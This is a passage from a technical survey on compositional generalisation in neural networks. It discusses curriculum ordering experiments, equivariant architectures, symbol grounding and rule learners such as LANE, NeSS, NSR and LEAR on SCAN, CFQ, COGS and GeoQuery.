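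The model averaged 28.1% on six benchmarks after training on single problems. Further training on linked pairs raised this to 34.4%, and a final stage with chains of three raised it to 36.4%. A model trained only on pairs reached 31.4%. This suggests that starting with single problems helps, but the comparison does not include a model trained on a random mixture of all three lengths.

A control experiment by Xu and colleagues shows that the links themselves matter. The average was 24.8% when the same two problems were put in one prompt without being linked, compared with 30.3% for the same number of linked pairs.

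### Combining stored facts

The best evidence that training order can matter by itself comes from *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained the smallest version of GPT-2 from scratch on facts about 500 invented people, such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert". The model then had to answer questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" without writing down intermediate steps. This question takes two hops, one for each relation. The test questions used new combinations of facts that had each appeared in training.

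With 20 relations, each extra hop multiplies the number of possible combinations by 20. About 20,000 training questions were enough for two hops, but four hops needed about two million. With half that number, accuracy on four hops was only 6.3%.

Yao and colleagues then added two- and three-hop questions to the four-hop training data, in one of two ways. The mixture included all the questions from the start. The curriculum started with two-hop questions, then added three-hop questions, and finally added four-hop questions. The easier questions and the total number of training steps were the same in both conditions. The curriculum reached perfect accuracy with about 100,000 four-hop questions, while the mixture still needed about two million.

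Experiments on the network's internal vectors suggest why. The network looks up one person after another, with the first hop in its early layers and later hops in deeper ones. With the curriculum, the lookup for the first hop forms early in training and later stages build on it, whereas a network trained without the curriculum has to learn the whole chain at once.

The theorem on mixtures suggests a smaller gap, but it covers a simplified network and gives every length an equal share. Yao and colleagues kept the number of easy questions fixed, so the share of easy questions fell as they added four-hop questions. This smaller share makes the mixture less useful at two million questions but does not explain why it failed at 100,000, where the curriculum succeeded with the same data.

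### Ordered examples inside the prompt

Examples can also come in a helpful order within a single input. Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, studied the function

$$y = b^{a^x} \bmod 59,$$

where "mod 59" means the remainder after division by 59. If a = 2, b = 6 and x = 3, the exponent is 2³ = 8, and 6⁸ leaves a remainder of 4. A transformer with eight layers received 24 pairs of x and y in each sequence and had to predict every y. The values of a and b stayed the same within a sequence but changed between sequences, so the network had to infer them.

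In a typical curriculum sequence, the first ten pairs came from the simpler function aˣ mod 59, the next ten from bˣ mod 59 and the last four from the full function. The comparison network saw the same kinds of examples, but each of its sequences contained only one function. Both networks had to handle new combinations of a and b, although each value had appeared in training in other combinations.

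The curriculum network made far fewer errors on the first example of the full function, before it had seen any answer for that function in the sequence. It also made fewer errors on later examples.

Lee and colleagues then used linear probes, simple classifiers that test whether a value can be read from a network's internal vectors. When the curriculum network worked on the full function, the probes could recover both b and the exponent aˣ mod 58, most accurately from the fifth and sixth layers. The probes recovered these values much less accurately from the comparison network.

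The exponent is informative because the network cannot copy it from the earlier examples. Those examples give aˣ mod 59, but the full function uses aˣ mod 58 because powers of b repeat every 58 steps. For instance, when a = 2 and x = 6, the earlier examples give 5, but the exponent is 6. The probes therefore suggest that the network infers a and uses it in a new calculation.

A probe can detect a value that the network never uses, so Lee and colleagues also tested the network's behaviour. They gave it examples of the simple functions with one pair of values for a and b, followed by examples of the full function with another pair. The network failed, and more examples of the full function did not help. A network trained with only four examples of each simple function and 16 of the full one improved slightly in the same test. It apparently used the simple functions for its first answer and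 then relied more on the examples of the full function.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of order. The comparison network never received the simple functions and the full function in the same sequence, so the benefit could come from having the simple functions in the prompt, whether or not they come first.

### People and networks learning locations

Some orderings help without going from easy to hard. Dekker, Otto and Summerfield (2022), in *Curriculum learning for human compositional generalization*, asked people to move a cartoon pirate to the right place on a screen. Each cue combined one of five colours with one of five shapes, giving 25 cues. One feature determined the row and the other the column in the grid version, while in the polar version they determined the distance from the centre and the angle. People received feedback on nine cues and had to work out the locations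 for the other 16, which tested systematicity.

The first experiment varied which nine cues people learned. An aligned set contained every shape in one colour and every colour in one shape, so only one feature changed at a time. A misaligned set came from the diagonals of the shape-colour grid, so both features changed together. The second experiment used only aligned sets and varied the training order. In the blocked order, people finished one feature before starting the other, while in the interleaved order the nine cues came in random order.

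The table shows the percentage of people and networks that generalised, meaning that the correct rule explained their answers to the new cues better than random guessing did. It leaves out the 127 of 605 participants who did not learn the training cues well enough.

| Condition | People | Standard network | Network with gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, aligned | about 74% | 0% | 83% |
| Grid, misaligned | 34% | 39% | 52% |
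| Polar, aligned | 84% | 0% | 90% |
| Polar, misaligned | 70% | 0% | 14% |
| Grid, blocked | 81% | 2% | 81% |
| Grid, interleaved | 60% | 0% | 75% |
| Polar, blocked | 92% | 21% | 84% |
| Polar, interleaved | 80% | 23% | 72% |

Aligned sets and blocked order both helped people, and the benefits were clearer in the grid version. Standard networks learned the training cues but mostly failed on new ones, and blocking did not help them. The networks' outputs could move the pirate horizontally, vertically, around the centre or away from it. Many combinations of these movements fit nine locations, but only one pair works for all 25.

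Dekker and colleagues changed this by adding gates that control which connections the network can use. If $x$ encodes the colour and shape, $W$ contains the ordinary weights and $U$ contains a second set of weights, the movement is

$$\hat z = \big(W \odot g_\tau(U)\big)\,x,$$

where $g_\tau(U)$ is 1 for a connection whose second weight exceeds the threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. The second weights follow a form of Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between things that occur together. All gates start closed. If the colour changes from one trial to the next and the horizontal position changes with it, the gate between them begins to open. An aligned, blocked order makes these pairings easy to detect because the other feature stays constant.

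The gated networks reproduced much of the human pattern, but they did far worse than people in the polar misaligned condition. The number of networks that generalised also did not differ significantly between blocked and interleaved training, though average scores favoured blocking.

Meta-learning can produce a similar effect without such gates. In *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (2024), networks trained this way generalised better when related trials came in blocks, while networks without meta-learning failed in either order.

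### Why the results differ

One possible reason is that curricula look useful only when the alternative contains too few easy examples. This fits the results for LANE, whose full training set had very few short commands, and Motwani and colleagues' comparison with chains of five. It also fits *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, where the random baseline contained equal shares of every training level and the curriculum had no advantage. But Yao and colleagues gave both networks the same easy questions and still found that order had a large effect.

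Sparse rewards help explain the difference between the two reinforcement learning studies. Before training, Motwani and colleagues' model solved 3.6% of the chains of five. If all the chains were equally hard, every attempt would fail in about 75% of groups of eight, and GRPO would learn nothing from those groups. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, the 1B Llama model already solved 39% of the hardest training problems in LinearDepth, so every attempt would fail in only about 2% of groups. That study also rewarded correct formatting, but this does not help a model distinguish correct numbers from wrong ones.

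Random order can work even when the hardest problems give almost no reward at first. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, analyse a small transformer that already knows each step and has to learn to put L steps together. Let Δ be the probability of the right next state minus that of an unrelated wrong one. Once the transformer rarely confuses one step with another, its success rate and the size of the gradient are approximately

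$$\text{success} \approx \Delta^L, \qquad \text{gradient} \propto \Delta^L(1-\Delta).$$

With Δ = 0.8, the success rate is 33% for 5 steps, 3.5% for 15 and 0.004% for 45. Practice on the shorter problems raises Δ. When Δ reaches 0.95, the rates are 77%, 46% and 10%, so the longest problems also give a useful signal. (In the full analysis, Δ is somewhat lower for longer problems.) As in the theorem on mixtures, the model learns from easy to hard even though the data are in random order.

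This works best when difficulty rises gradually. If the gap between one length and the next is large, the model has to master the shorter problems almost perfectly before it makes visible progress on the longer ones. In Huang and colleagues' experiments with multiplication, the model progressed steadily when the training mixture increased the number of digits in small steps. When the gaps were large, it made no progress on the harder problems for long periods, and sometimes none at all.

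Yao and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning, so rewards cannot explain their result. But their network faced a similar difficulty, because its training questions gave only the final answer and not the people in between. The supervised training in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* included every intermediate step, and Huang and colleagues prove that such feedback lets their transformer learn problems too long for it to learn from final rewards alone. Together, the studies suggest that order matters most when a model has to discover the intermediate steps and rarely reaches the right answer by itself. LANE was also in that position. None of these studies varied the order and the initial success rate in the same experiment, which would test this explanation directly.

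Poor measures of difficulty are a less likely explanation. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* measures difficulty by counting steps, quantities or characters, and the untrained models' accuracy generally fell as these counts rose. Zhu and colleagues tried two different measures, and random order did best with both. The size of each increase in difficulty may matter more than the measure. Each new level of LinearDepth adds one step of arithmetic, while Motwani and colleagues added a whole word problem each time. Their untrained model's accuracy dropped from 83% to 35% with the first added problem.

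Knowing the parts from pretraining is also not enough for a model to combine them. Motwani and colleagues' model solved 82.8% of single problems. If its errors had been independent, it would have solved about 39% of five-problem chains. It solved only 3.6%, which shows that carrying results from one problem to the next was difficult in itself. Further practice on single problems barely changed the score on chains. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports the same pattern for operations on five data structures, such as arrays and heaps. Practising the operations separately was not enough for models to learn to combine them, whereas practising sequences taught them both the operations and how to combine them.

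Pretraining may replace the easy first stage of a curriculum when it has taught the model short combinations. The 3B Llama model in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* could already solve 75% of five-step problems before its extra training, so it had little to learn from an easy first stage.

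## What the methods assume about their symbols

Rule learners depend on regularities in SCAN's symbols, such as verbs that mostly work the same way and a fixed vocabulary. Designers built some of these regularities into the systems, which had to learn the rest.

### A closed list of symbols

A neural network such as CGPS, which Li, Zhao and colleagues (2019) describe in *Compositional Generalization for Primitive Substitutions*, looks up each input word in a table with one vector per vocabulary entry. If the vocabulary has $U$ entries, a word is a list of $U$ numbers, all 0 except a 1 at the word's position, and this 1 selects the word's vector. The network chooses each output symbol from a second fixed list.

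Suppose someone gives a trained network the command "blick twice". *Equivariant Transduction through Invariant Alignment* (White and Cotterell, 2022) uses this example to point out that a person can know the action should happen twice without knowing what "blick" means. The network has no vector for "blick". Depending on the software, the program stops with an error, treats the word as a generic unknown word or gives it an untrained random vector. LANE has the right rule, y twice → Y Y, but it cannot put BLICK in slot y because its Solver can only write actions from its list.

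"Jump" is not new in this sense, because the Jump split's training set includes it as a one-word command, so the network learns a vector for it.

The same is true of "daxy", an invented adjective that Lake and Baroni used to test translation from English to French. They trained an LSTM on 10,000 short sentence pairs that began with phrases such as "I am" and "he is", and added 1,000 copies of "I am daxy" with its translation, "je suis daxiste". The test had eight sentences:

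- "you are daxy" and "he is daxy"
- "I am not daxy", "you are not daxy" and "he is not daxy"
- "I am very daxy", "you are very daxy" and "he is very daxy"

Of the eight test sentences containing "daxy", the LSTM translated only "he is daxy" correctly. With "tired" in place of "daxy", it got all eight right, but "tired" had occurred in 80 different constructions in training. Reducing the 1,000 copies of "I am daxy" to 100 made no difference. The LSTM got none right with ten copies or with a single copy, which is the closest this test comes to a new word.

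Lake's permutation training relaxes the assumption slightly, since the network infers each verb's meaning from the support examples. But Lake fixed the list of verbs before training, so a word outside it still has no vector.

The designers also divide the input into symbols. SCAN commands arrive as separate words, and HINT supplies one image per handwritten symbol. NSR therefore has to recognise each symbol but does not have to find where each one begins and ends. Li and colleagues, who designed NSR, expect a large and noisy set of concepts to slow its training, because it would have to search more possible trees.

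### Interchangeable symbols

Li and colleagues give formal definitions of two properties that they consider essential for compositional generalisation. Let $\Phi$ be the function that maps each input to its output, and let $P$ be a group of permutations, which is a set of rearrangements that can be combined and undone. For a permutation $p$, let $T_p$ rearrange the symbols in an input and $T'_p$ the corresponding symbols in an output. Then $\Phi$ is equivariant if

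$$\Phi(T_p x) = T'_p\,\Phi(x) \quad \text{for every input } x \text{ and every } p \in P.$$

For example, let $p$ swap "walk" with "jump" and WALK with JUMP. The command "walk after jump" gives JUMP WALK. Applying $p$ to the command gives "jump after walk", whose output is WALK JUMP. Applying $p$ to the original output also gives WALK JUMP.

Compositionality concerns an operation $T_c$ that combines two inputs and an operation $T'_c$ that combines two outputs. The function $\Phi$ is compositional if such operations exist and

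$$\Phi\big(T_c(x_1, x_2)\big) = T'_c\big(\Phi(x_1), \Phi(x_2)\big) \quad \text{for all } x_1 \text{ and } x_2.$$

If $T_c$ joins two phrases with "and", and $T'_c$ joins two action sequences, then "run" and "jump twice" combine into "run and jump twice", whose output is RUN JUMP JUMP.

Taken literally, this definition excludes nothing. $T_c$ could return $x_1$ and ignore $x_2$, and $T'_c$ could do the same with the outputs. Both sides would then equal $\Phi(x_1)$, so even a table of random outputs would count as compositional. The definition becomes useful once the operations are specified, as "and" is in the example. The operations must also follow the way phrases group together. Adding "twice" to the end of "walk and jump" repeats only the jump, so "twice" does not apply to the meaning of the whole string.

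Li and colleagues associate equivariance with systematicity, and compositionality with generalisation to longer inputs. They also hypothesise that any model that generalises compositionally has both properties.

Jonathan Gordon and three co-authors built equivariance into a recurrent network in *Permutation Equivariant Models for Compositional Generalization in Language* (2020). The network represents a word $w$ with one row for each permutation $g$ in the group:

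$$e(w)_g = \omega(g^{-1}w),$$

where $\omega$ gives each word a learned vector and $g^{-1}$ undoes $g$. A group that only swaps "walk" and "jump" has two members, the swap and the permutation that changes nothing, so each word has two rows.

| Word | Row for no change | Row for the swap |
|---|---|---|
| walk | vector for "walk" | vector for "jump" |
| jump | vector for "jump" | vector for "walk" |
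| twice | vector for "twice" | vector for "twice" |

"Walk" and "jump" have the same two rows in opposite order. The weights in later layers depend only on how two rows are related and not on which rows they are, so reversing the rows at the input reverses them throughout the network. The last layer computes the score of an action $y$ as

$$\sum_{h} \phi(h)\cdot\rho(h^{-1}y),$$

where $\phi(h)$ is the row for permutation $h$ and $\rho$ gives each action a learned vector. Reversing the rows therefore exchanges the scores of WALK and JUMP. When training makes WALK WALK the likely output for "walk twice", it makes JUMP JUMP equally likely for "jump twice".

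This design builds in information about how verbs correspond to actions. Its group permutes the verbs and the actions in matching order, so once the network has learned that "walk" means WALK, it follows that "jump" means JUMP. The network therefore does not need the one-word command "jump" that the Jump split provides.

White and Cotterell measure how far such a network can generalise from one example by its orbit, the set of examples that the group's permutations can turn it into. They use a group that shifts all four verbs along a list: "walk" becomes "look", "look" becomes "run", "run" becomes "jump" and "jump" becomes "walk". The orbit of "walk after run" then has four members:

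- walk after run
- look after jump
- run after walk
- jump after look

But there are 16 commands of this form, and "walk after jump" is not in the orbit. The guarantee does not cover it because each permutation changes both verbs together.

White and Cotterell's own network removes this restriction by separating two decisions. An aligner selects which input word each output symbol comes from. It receives only word classes, so "walk left after run" becomes "verb, direction, after, verb". The other part translates the selected word and is equivariant. Once the network has learned the right alignment, each verb can change independently, and the orbit grows to 4 × 4 = 16. White and Cotterell observed this during training: the 16 commands began in four groups with different probabilities and later all had the same probability. The network scored 100% on Jump and Around Right, ahead of Gordon and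 colleagues' network, but only 28.5% on Length.

In both designs, a person has to specify the interchangeable words. White and Cotterell used the four verbs for Jump and the two directions for Around Right, so the choice reflected what each split would test. *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* (2025) reused Gordon and colleagues' network with a larger vocabulary and extended the group from four verbs to eight by hand. *Efficient Model-Agnostic Multi-Group Equivariant Networks* (2023) adds "up" and "down" to SCAN, and its splits need groups of up to eight permutations. White and Cotterell consider having to specify a group a key obstacle to using these networks on real tasks. NeSS, NSR and Lake and Baroni's MLC avoid this by learning which words behave alike, which MLC does from training data that keeps reassigning the words' meanings.

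Equivariance also can't introduce a symbol that never appeared in training, unless a person has already placed it in a group. *Toward Compositional Generalization in Object-Oriented World Modeling* (2022) states a similar condition for models that predict how a scene changes. A model that is equivariant to replacing objects can handle any new set of them if each object has appeared in some training scene.

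An equivariant network gives wrong answers if its symmetry group is too broad. In SCAN-ADJ, a task introduced with CGPS, adjectives for colour, size and material come in any order in the input but in a fixed order in the output. "Push blue metal small cube" gives PUSH CUBE SMALL BLUE METAL. Swapping "blue" with "small" gives "push small metal blue cube", which has the same correct output. A network equivariant to this swap would wrongly produce PUSH CUBE BLUE SMALL METAL. Swapping "blue" with "yellow" is safe because both are colours.

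Each adjective in SCAN-ADJ has two roles, unlike a word in SCAN. Its class determines its position, and the word itself determines the translation. CGPS scored 100% on SCAN-ADJ, while an ordinary LSTM scored 2.1%, so a network can learn such classes without being given a group.

### One meaning for each symbol

In SCAN, "walk" always means WALK. In the "daxy" test, however, "you are" has two common French translations, the familiar "tu es" and the plural or polite "vous êtes". Both occur often in the training data, but the test accepts only "tu es".

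NeSS matched the expected translations perfectly in two of five runs and scored 62.5% in the other three. That is five of the eight sentences, and exactly three of the eight contain "you are". Chen and colleagues therefore also scored the translations by meaning, and NeSS got 100% in every run. CGPS also scored 62.5% on exact matches and 100% when its designers counted other valid translations. NSR scored 100% with both French forms of "you are" accepted, while an ordinary recurrent network scored 12.5% and a Transformer 14.4%.

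The low exact-match scores are a fault of the test, because "you are daxy" doesn't indicate who is addressed, and a person would also need that context to choose between the two forms. The perfect scores are also only modest evidence about translation, because the test has just eight sentences and one new word. Training contained each sentence pattern with an average of 22 other words in place of "daxy", so a system could succeed by learning the whole pattern and inserting "daxiste". This makes the test more like SCAN's Jump split than its Length split.

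The test also avoids the complication that French adjectives agree with their subjects. "They are daxy" would need the plural "daxistes", so the adjective's form would depend on another word in the sentence. None of the eight sentences requires this.

LANE and NeSS translate each phrase without its surroundings, so they have trouble when a word's translation depends on another word. They must then translate a longer phrase that contains both words, as NeSS does for "turn left" and "turn right". This is harmless for two phrases, but a language with many such cases would need a separate entry for each combination, which is the memorisation that the rules were meant to replace.

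NSR has a stricter limit because its programs are deterministic, so the same symbols in the same tree always produce the same value. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents NSR from representing several acceptable translations of one sentence. For example, it can produce a valid translation of "you are", but it can't represent both valid translations. REDUCE in NeSS is less restricted because its network assigns a probability to each possible translation.

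### Outputs that later steps can use

A rule can be applied to the result of another only if it can take that result as input. This is rarely a concern in a symbolic system. LANE's memory stores WALK WALK in the same form whichever rule produced it, and every SCAN phrase has the same kind of value, a list of actions. But an ordinary network passes vectors between steps, and two vectors that stand for the same symbol can be quite different.

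*CTL++* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2022) studies this problem with eight symbols, written as numbers, and 32 functions, written as letters. Each function maps every symbol to a different symbol. The input "d a b 3" means d(a(b(3))), so the network must apply b to 3, then a to the result, then d. An older version of the task tests networks on longer chains of functions than those in training. CTL++ instead divides the functions into groups and withholds certain combinations from training.

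Suppose a and b belong to one group and c and d to another. In the Repeating variant, training chains stay within a group, as in "a b 3" and "c d 5", while test chains alternate between groups, as in "a c 3". The Alternating variant reverses this. Both training sets include every function applied by itself to every symbol, so training covers all the parts.

| Network | Ordinary test | Repeating | Alternating |
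|---|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional LSTM | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Transformer | 100% | 75% | 21% |
| Neural Data Router | 100% | 75% | 34% |

The Neural Data Router, a modified Transformer, solves the older test of longer chains perfectly. But it exceeded 95% accuracy in only 32% of its runs on Repeating and in none on Alternating, so its success with longer chains did not carry over to new combinations of functions. The Transformer's figures somewhat overstate its performance, because they include only the 25 of 50 runs that converged.

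Each function produces the symbol 6 from exactly one input, so Csordás and colleagues could then compare the vectors for 6 across all the functions. In a failed run of the Neural Data Router on Repeating, these vectors fell into two clusters that matched the two groups of functions. Functions in one group had never received a 6 in the other group's form, so they could not process it reliably. In successful runs, each symbol had one form that all the functions shared.

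The symbol 3 was split less completely in the same failed run. One cluster came only from functions in the first group, and the other came from functions in both groups. When Csordás and colleagues tested pairs of functions directly, the second group could use only about half of the first group's outputs for this symbol, as expected from the clusters. This result makes the explanation more convincing than a comparison of vectors alone would.

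Single-function examples did not prevent the problem, although the researchers had expected them to because all functions share the same input and output vectors in these examples. Such an example only requires the last layer to recognise the answer. That layer can map two different vectors to 6 even if they are not interchangeable as inputs to another function.

In a third variant, Staged, Csordás and colleagues used the training data to control how much the groups had in common. Two sets of functions each passed outputs to their own set of later functions and to a set shared by both. Without the shared set, a network could solve every training example with two incompatible representations of each symbol. Perfect test accuracy required 16 of the 32 functions to be shared and each shared function to receive six of the eight symbols from both sides. Natural language is unlikely to provide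 that much overlap for every pair of functions. Csordás and colleagues caution that solving CTL++ would not by itself prove that a network generalises systematically.

NeSS handles symbols partly like a symbolic system and partly like an ordinary network. Its machine stores exact pieces of output, but its controller processes them as vectors.

### Symbols from raw input

Most of these systems receive symbols directly. When the input is images or sound, a system must first identify the symbols, a step called symbol grounding. NSR does this on HINT, where its image network identifies 93.5% of symbols correctly and most often confuses opening and closing brackets. Across HINT's five test sets, NSR averaged 90.1% when given symbols and 76.0% when given images.

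Shahid and Rothe (2026), in *Grounding vs. Compositionality*, tested whether a network that has learned to recognise symbols can also reason with new combinations of them. They used pictures of number puzzles and supplied the rules as logical formulas, such as the Sudoku rule that all the digits in a row must be different. Their networks give each statement a truth value between 0 and 1 so that backpropagation can train them. If two statements have truth values $a$ and $b$, the value of "both are true" is $\max(0, a + b - 1)$, which gives 0.7 for 0.9 and 0.8.

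The baseline, which Shahid and Rothe call grounding-only, goes from the picture to a full solution in one step. Their own model, the Iterative Logic Tensor Network (iLTN), takes several steps:

1. An image network gives each cell of the puzzle a probability for every digit.
2. The model measures how badly these probabilities violate the rules and adjusts them to reduce the violation.
3. It makes a nearly definite choice for each cell with the Gumbel softmax, which CPG also uses.
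4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until a small network stops the process.

Training compares the probabilities with the correct solution after every round, so the model receives feedback on intermediate steps as well as its final answer. Shahid and Rothe tested three kinds of novelty.

| Test | Training puzzles | Test puzzles | Grounding-only | iLTN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New entities | digits 0–4 as clues | digits 5–9 as clues | 4 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
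| New relations | all digits must differ | arithmetic rules added | 22% | 52% |
| New chains of rules | short deductions | long deductions | 4% | 36% |

Both models recognised about 95% of the training digits, so a difference in recognition does not explain the gap. Shahid and Rothe conclude that grounding is necessary but not sufficient, and that reasoning needs its own training objective.

The experiment supports the first half of this more clearly than the second. The two models differ in both training objective and design, since only iLTN can revise its answer over several rounds. The baseline was also trained to produce full solutions, not just to recognise digits. A version of iLTN that kept the rounds but received feedback only at the end would show whether the extra objective matters.

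Only the third test fits the definition of compositional generalisation as new combinations of parts seen in training. The digits 5 to 9 are new parts, and neither model could name them. According to Shahid and Rothe, iLTN still gave different digits clearly separate vectors, so it could apply the rule that they must differ. A puzzle in this test presumably counts as "solved" if its answer satisfies the rules, even if the digits have the wrong names. In the second test, the researchers added the arithmetic rules to the model as formulas at test time, so it had to apply the rules but not discover them.

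Surprisingly, when Shahid and Rothe gave iLTN the correct symbols and trained it only to reason, it did worse than the full model, which had to read images. Its score for satisfying the rules fell from 0.76 to 0.45, and it solved on average eight fewer puzzles out of 50. They suggest that training on uncertain input makes the learned reasoning more robust, but they did not test this. NSR, by contrast, does better on HINT with symbols than with images. It uses exact programs, which noisy input cannot improve, whereas iLTN's judgements about digits come from small trained networks.

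### What each system receives and what it learns

In the table, "supplied" means the designers specify something or the architecture guarantees it, and "learned" means the system infers it from examples. The rule synthesiser is Nye and colleagues' system, whose variables come from its meta-grammar.

| System | List of symbols | Which symbols are interchangeable | Meanings of symbols | Outputs that later steps can use | Symbols from raw input |
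|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LANE | supplied | variables supplied, their use learned | learned | supplied | not attempted |
| NeSS | supplied | learned | learned | storage supplied, categories learned | not attempted |
| Rule synthesiser | supplied | supplied as variables | learned | supplied | not attempted |
| MLC | supplied | learned from reassigned meanings | learned anew in each episode | learned | not attempted |
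| Gordon and colleagues' network | supplied | supplied | learned for one symbol per group, the rest follow | learned | not attempted |
| NSR | supplied | learned | learned | supplied | learned on HINT |
| CPG | supplied | supplied in the grammar | learned on SCAN, supplied on COGS | supplied | not attempted |
| iLTN | supplied | supplied in the logical rules | learned | format supplied | learned |

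## How far learned rules carry to other tasks and to natural language

A system can score 100% on SCAN because its design happens to fit SCAN. Researchers have therefore also tested rule learners and other specialised networks on string manipulation and arithmetic, larger artificial fragments of English, and questions that people wrote.

### String manipulation and arithmetic

Li and colleagues adapted NeSS's source code for PCFG SET and HINT so they could compare NeSS with NSR. In PCFG SET, training examples contain up to eight functions, while examples in the productivity test contain at least nine.

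| System | Random split | Systematicity | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSR | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Best Transformer | not reported | 96% | 85% |
| Recurrent network | 79% | 53% | 30% |
| NeSS, adapted | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% |

Li and colleagues say NeSS failed because its operations cannot express PCFG SET's binary functions, which take two strings, and because its search for traces struggles with the large vocabulary and long sequences. The search problem is easy to accept, since NeSS has a fixed budget for each example and every extra symbol adds choices. The claim about binary functions is more puzzling, because on SCAN the same operations handle "and", which also joins two phrases.

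NeSS has trouble with functions that change the contents of a string. Its CONCAT operations can copy and reorder finished pieces of output, but they cannot change anything within a piece. To compute "swap repeat A B", NeSS would first build A B A B as a single piece, then have to swap its first and last letters. Only REDUCE could do that, and REDUCE relies on an ordinary network.

The score on the random split suggests that the adapted system also failed to train properly. With degenerate traces alone, NeSS should be able to match an ordinary recurrent network, which scores 79% on that split. The result is good evidence that NeSS is hard to adapt, but it doesn't measure how well its rules would generalise if it learned the task.

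On HINT, the adapted NeSS again scored about 0%, even with symbols as input instead of images. NSR did much better than a Transformer on average, but not on every kind of test.

| Test expressions | NSR, images | Transformer, images | NSR, symbols | Transformer, symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training, new handwriting | 88.5% | 88.4% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| New, familiar length and values | 86.2% | 86.0% | 97.3% | 96.8% |
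| Longer | 67.1% | 62.5% | 83.7% | 78.2% |
| Larger values | 83.2% | 10.9% | 95.9% | 11.7% |
| Longer, with larger values | 58.2% | 19.0% | 77.6% | 22.4% |
| Average | 76.0% | 53.1% | 90.1% | 61.5% |

NSR's average lead of 23 points on images comes almost entirely from the two tests with larger values. Its counting program for addition works for numbers of any size. On expressions that are longer but don't have larger values, its lead is about five points.

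Even when NSR receives the exact symbols, its accuracy falls from 97.3% to 83.7% on longer expressions. Li and colleagues tested the modules separately to find the source of the errors. The parser linked every digit correctly, but only 95.9% of operators and 64.3% of brackets. Misplaced brackets rarely matter because a bracket has no value of its own, but a misplaced operator can change the answer, and longer expressions have more operators. With correct trees, the learned programs gave the right answer 98.5% of the time. The remaining errors came from multiplication, which calls itself repeatedly and sometimes exceeded the recursion limit.

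### Larger grammars

CGPS, the first SCAN method that researchers tried on CFQ, failed on that dataset, which has 443 rules. Furrer and colleagues chose CGPS to represent networks designed for SCAN. Its design relies on the assumption that each output symbol comes from some input word, but a CFQ query also contains symbols, such as SELECT, that match nothing in the question. Furrer and colleagues therefore added tokens to the start of each question as a source for these symbols, and tuned the network's settings for CFQ.

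CGPS nearly solved SCAN's Jump split, but on CFQ's maximum compound divergence (MCD) splits it scored 7.1%, below an ordinary LSTM with attention (14.9%) and a Transformer (17.8%). It also did worse than ordinary networks on splits with moderate divergence, so the extreme difficulty of the MCD splits doesn't explain the result. A network designed to learn algorithms did even worse, scoring 2.8% on the MCD splits and at most 56.6% on a random split.

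Neither of these networks learns explicit rules. Furrer and colleagues did not test LANE or Nye and colleagues' rule synthesiser, but expected both to need substantial changes for CFQ. One of their examples, "Did M0 and M1 direct M2 and M3?", suggests why. It becomes a query with four clauses, because each person must be paired with each film. LANE's templates can repeat and reorder stored pieces, but they can't split the piece for "M0 and M1" to pair its members with those of another piece.

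Liu and colleagues, a group that includes several of LANE's designers, built LEAR (Learning Algebraic Recombination) for tasks of this kind. Instead of writing templates, LEAR chooses from a list of operations on meanings:

1. A Composer, similar to LANE's, merges neighbouring words into a tree and marks some phrases as units. Each unit gets one of two or three types, and the vector for the type replaces the phrase's own vector. The types work much like variables in LANE.
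2. An Interpreter gives each of the smallest units a meaning from a table of candidates. It uses the surrounding words, because "editor" is a relation in "Is M0 an editor of M1?" but a property in "Is M0 an Italian editor?"
3. For each larger unit, the Interpreter picks an operation, and an ordinary program carries it out on the meanings of the parts.

LEAR uses only two operations for CFQ, conjunction and JOIN. In "Who directed and edited M0?", conjunction combines the two verbs into one relation, and JOIN applies that relation to the film M0 to represent whoever directed and edited it. COGS needs 17 operations. One of them puts a noun into a verb's agent, theme or recipient slot, and LEAR learns which slot to use.

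Like LANE, LEAR uses reinforcement learning. Its reward compares the set of clauses in its answer with the correct set, so a partly correct query earns partial credit regardless of clause order. LEAR averaged 90.9% on CFQ's three MCD splits, where the previous best was 67.3%. It scored 97.7% on the COGS tests with omitted patterns.

| Version of LEAR | CFQ | COGS |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 90.9% | 97.7% |
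| Phrases keep their own vectors | 85.4% | 94.5% |
| Phrase vectors include surrounding words | 87.9% | 94.0% |
| No Tree-LSTM | 30.4% | 80.7% |
| No easy-to-hard training | 71.9% | not used in the full system |

When Liu and colleagues stopped LEAR from replacing phrases with types, its accuracy on CFQ fell by less than six points. The comparable change hurt LANE far more, since LANE then had to decode the whole output from a single vector, while LEAR still builds its output with exact operations. Much of LEAR's generalisation must therefore come from those operations and from the Tree-LSTM that finds the structure. The curriculum also matters less in LEAR than in LANE. LEAR trains first on CFQ questions of fewer than 11 words and then on all of them, but without the first stage its results are lower and vary widely between runs.

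The designers have to supply a new list of operations for each task, along with the types of meaning each operation accepts. They also narrow down the possible word meanings before training by counting which words and meanings occur together. On COGS this leaves one candidate meaning for each of 731 words and phrases. LEAR's scores therefore show that a network can learn the structure of a much larger artificial language when people have already defined how meanings can combine.

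### Questions that people wrote

GeoQuery contains questions about US geography from real users, who can phrase the same request in many ways, whereas a grammar generates the sentences in COGS and CFQ. On a split where the test queries follow patterns absent from training, LEAR scored 84.1%, compared with 82.2% for the best earlier system and 46.0% for a standard sequence-to-sequence network. For this dataset, Liu and colleagues wrote the table of word meanings by hand and added two rules to correct the output format.

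Shaw, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation*, tested whether success on SCAN predicts success on questions like these. They also built a rule learner of their own, NQG, which needs no list of operations for each task. NQG starts with one rule for each training example, which is pure memorisation, and then looks for more general rules that make others unnecessary. It tries to minimise the total

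$$L = l_N C_N + l_T C_T - \sum_{(x,y)} \log_2 \frac{|Z_{x,y}|}{|Z_{x,*}|}.$$

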